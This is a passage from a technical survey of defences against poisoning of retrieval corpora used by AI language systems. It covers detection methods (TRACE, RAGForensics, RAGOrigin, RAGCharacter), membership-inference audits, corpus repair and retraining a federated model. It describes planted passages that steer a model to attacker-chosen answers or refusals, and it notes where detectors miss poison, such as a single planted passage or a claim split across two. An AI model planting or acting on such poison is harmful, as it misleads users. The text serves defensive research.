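For this reason, the researchers suggest first asking the model the question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error probably comes from the model. This check recognised 97% of errors that occurred without poisoning. It is less suited to errors caused by an outdated page that was not planted as poison, since the model might answer correctly without that page.

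### Token influence

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, describe TRACE, which looks for poison before the reader answers and so needs no report. It measures how strongly each token in a passage affects the probability that the reader will begin its reply with a fixed phrase, "Yes, the answer is:". The influence of token i is

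$$\text{Influence}(x_i)=\big\|\nabla_{x_i}\log P(y\mid x_{1:n})\big\|_2$$

where y is the fixed phrase, x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub> are the vectors that represent the tokens, and the gradient ∇ shows how much the probability would change if x<sub>i</sub> changed slightly.

TRACE takes the five most influential tokens in each retrieved passage, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. It keeps any word or phrase that recurs in enough of the passages, then repeats the measurement with that phrase in place of the fixed one. It raises an alert if the same influential words again recur across passages. In the most sensitive setting, these words revealed the attacker's answer for about 90% of questions in two of the three question sets and over 70% in the third.

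That setting detected more than 90% of attacks with nearly every reader tested, while the strictest one kept false alarms below 8%. A balanced setting detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. TRACE needs the reader's gradients, so operators can use it only with models they run themselves.

As with filters, most alerts would be false if attacks were rare. If one question in 1,000 were under attack, only about one in 150 alerts at the balanced setting would be real. Chen, Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE as a first screen before further investigation.

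TRACE can also raise false alarms when honest passages agree. Its false-alarm rate was 39% on 17 clean questions for which at least three retrieved passages supported the correct answer. Hospitals that copied the same national guideline could trigger many such alerts. When only one passage is planted, there is no repetition for TRACE to detect, and when a claim is split between two passages, there may not be enough.

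The three methods compare as follows. The table uses TRACE's balanced setting, and the figures for RAGForensics exclude refusal attacks.

| | RAGForensics | RAGOrigin | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a user's report | Yes | Yes | No |
| Needs the correct answer | No | No | No |
| Access to models | Can query a judging model | Can query the reader; sees a small model's probabilities | Sees the reader's gradients |
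| Poison found | At least 96.8% of planted passages | Over 99% of planted passages | 88% of attacked questions |
| False alarms | Up to 2.7% of good passages examined | Up to 3% of good passages examined | 13% of clean questions |
| Poison spread over several documents | Steady from 5 to 40 passages | Misses up to 3% with 5 to 50 passages | Relies on repetition; may miss one or two passages |

The researchers measured the rates for RAGForensics and RAGOrigin on answers they already knew came from an attack. A consortium would start from reports, some of which could be mistaken or dishonest. A manufacturer could report a correct answer about its product recall as wrong, and either system might then flag the honest passages that supported that answer. *Who Taught the Lie?* acknowledges this risk and recommends that a person check before anything is deleted. Since neither system establishes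 what is true, that person would need a source outside the corpus, such as the manufacturer's official recall notice.

### Finding the guilty phrase

Deleting a whole passage can also remove useful text. RAGCharacter, the system in *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026), is designed to locate the exact words that caused a wrong answer. It records the passages and the full prompt behind every answer. When an answer looks suspicious, the system first hides text matching the answer in those passages and runs the reader again. If the wrong answer persists, it hides up to five passages one at a time, then sentences within the most influential passage, then phrases, and keeps the shortest piece whose removal changes the answer. If the poison is in several places, it repeats the search up to three times.

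On Natural Questions, at most 13% of the text it marked was clean under any of the five attacks, averaged over six readers. On MS-MARCO, whose passages are noisier, the figure rose to 23% for the hardest attack. The coordinator of a shared corpus shouldn't edit a participant's document, since that would invalidate its signature, but the coordinator could hide the passage and ask the owner for a corrected version.

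The same tests suggest that tracing may become harder as readers decline to answer more often. GPT-5 mini, one of the readers, gave a traceable planted answer to only 3% to 10% of the questions under attack and declined to answer 88% to 97%. The main harm to users was then a missing answer, and a refusal contains no false claim that a tracing program could match to a document.

### When participants keep their documents private

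RAGForensics and RAGOrigin both assume that the operator can read the whole corpus. In a federation, each owner could run one of these programs on its own collection and hand over only the flagged passages. That would help with careless owners, but a hostile owner could report that it found nothing. The coordinator can still check an owner's influence from outside by comparing the answers with and without that owner's collection in the search. If the federation already merges passages inside protected hardware, a tracing program could run there too and reveal only the identifier and owner of a suspicious passage.

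An auditor who already has a suspicious text can also test whether a closed corpus contains it. Researchers call this membership inference and usually study it as an attack on privacy. *Mask-based Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) connects it with copyright and data-protection disputes, in which someone wants to know whether a system holds their text. A consortium could use membership inference to check whether other collections hold copies of a planted document, or whether an owner has deleted such a document.

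The simplest test asks the system whether the document's text is among its retrieved passages, but the system may refuse such an obvious probe. Other tests hide words in the text and ask the system to fill them in, or measure how closely its output resembles the text. *E-MIA* (Guan, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) explains that similarity scores for present and absent documents often overlap, because a model can write plausibly about the subject without the document. Its test instead gives the system an exam on details such as dates, numbers, definitions and conditions, and counts the document as present if the score is high enough.

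More questions make the exam more reliable. Suppose a system answers 90% of the questions correctly with the document and 60% without it, and the pass mark is 80%. If the errors are independent, a ten-question exam gives a false positive for 17% of absent documents. A 40-question exam reduces that to 0.6% and detects 98% of the documents that are present. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) used 30 questions per document and reports near-perfect results on several datasets.

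*Towards Copyright Protection for Knowledge Bases of Retrieval-augmented Language Models via Reasoning* (2025) calls such tests arguably unsuitable for proving that someone has used a knowledge base, because they produce many false positives. One likely cause is that another document contains the same facts. A system whose corpus holds only a summary of a guideline may pass an exam on the full guideline, and asking more questions about the shared facts would not help distinguish the two. The model may also have learned the facts in training. *SMA* (2025) addresses this by trying to determine whether content came from the model's training data, the retrieval corpus or the user's own input.

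A low score doesn't prove that a document is absent either. The retriever may have ranked it too low, or the reader may have ignored it. False claims may make planted documents easier to test for, since few other sources would contain the same details, but a reader that rejects those claims would fail the exam even if the document was retrieved.

Membership tests can't find poisoned documents that nobody has seen yet, because the auditor needs a document's text to write the questions. They also can't show who added a document, whether it has harmed anyone, or whether a model was trained on it. The tests conflict with privacy, since a rival could use them to learn what a hospital or firm keeps in its collection. Xu and colleagues describe defences that suppress the signals these tests rely on, but a consortium that installs one would make its own audits harder.

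### Repairing the corpus

Once a reviewer has confirmed that a passage is bad, the coordinator can repair the corpus in this order:

1. Hide the passage from every search, along with any copies in other collections, caches or summaries. Keep a sealed copy as evidence.
2. Use the provenance log to find the contributor's other documents, starting with those from the same upload or on the same subject. Review them before deleting any, because most may be sound.
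3. Use the answer log to find the questions for which the reader saw the passage, and ask them again. If an answer is still wrong, trace it again.
4. Add a reliable document if the corpus has none on the subject.
5. Tell the people who received the wrong answers.

Asking the question again also helps to separate errors caused by poison from the model's own mistakes. If an error persists after RAGForensics has removed everything it flagged, Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that it did not come from an attack. They then add a correct passage, written so that the retriever will find it, and this improved accuracy in their tests. The conclusion that there was no attack is less safe when RAGForensics may have missed some of the poison, as it did in the refusal attacks.

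### Repairing a model that trained on the passage

None of these steps changes a model that has already trained on the passage. A consortium could retrain the model without it, or try machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to remove the effect of chosen data without full retraining. The studies of RAGForensics, RAGOrigin, TRACE and RAGCharacter all used models that had not trained on the poisoned corpus, so none of them tests either remedy. The survey by Xu and colleagues also excludes knowledge held only in a model's parameters. Deleting passages reduced attack success to near zero in the RAGOrigin study, but that result may therefore not carry over to a system like CoRAG.

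The coordinator could remove the bad passage and retrain from the last model saved before any participant retrieved it, which should be a reliable repair. For example, if a participant first retrieved the passage in round 4 of ten, the coordinator would return to the model saved after round 3 and repeat the last seven rounds. This requires a saved model from every round and a record of which passages each participant retrieved. Participants could keep those records themselves and tell the coordinator only the round in which they first retrieved the passage, without revealing their training questions.

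Subtracting the passage's effect from the final model would take less computation but be less exact. From round 5 on, every participant trained from the altered model, which may have led them to retrieve different passages and make different changes. Subtracting the round 4 shift would not reverse those later changes.

Retraining may not be worthwhile for every bad passage. If one participant retrieved the passage once, and the training answer was correct, its effect on the shared model is probably small. To check, the coordinator could remove the passage from the store and compare the current model with the last one saved before the passage appeared, using the affected questions and others on the same subject. Some differences would be normal because the older model has had less training. Retraining is much easier to justify if the current model does worse mainly on that subject, or if many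 participants retrieved the passage.

A participant that planted a passage on purpose may also have trained on false answers to make the retriever favour that passage. Removing the passage would then not be enough, and the coordinator would have to restore the model from before the participant's first suspect update and repeat the later rounds without that participant. Methods for tracing malicious participants in federated learning might help identify who planted the passage. But they could also implicate honest participants, because those who retrieve a planted passage send harmful updates too.
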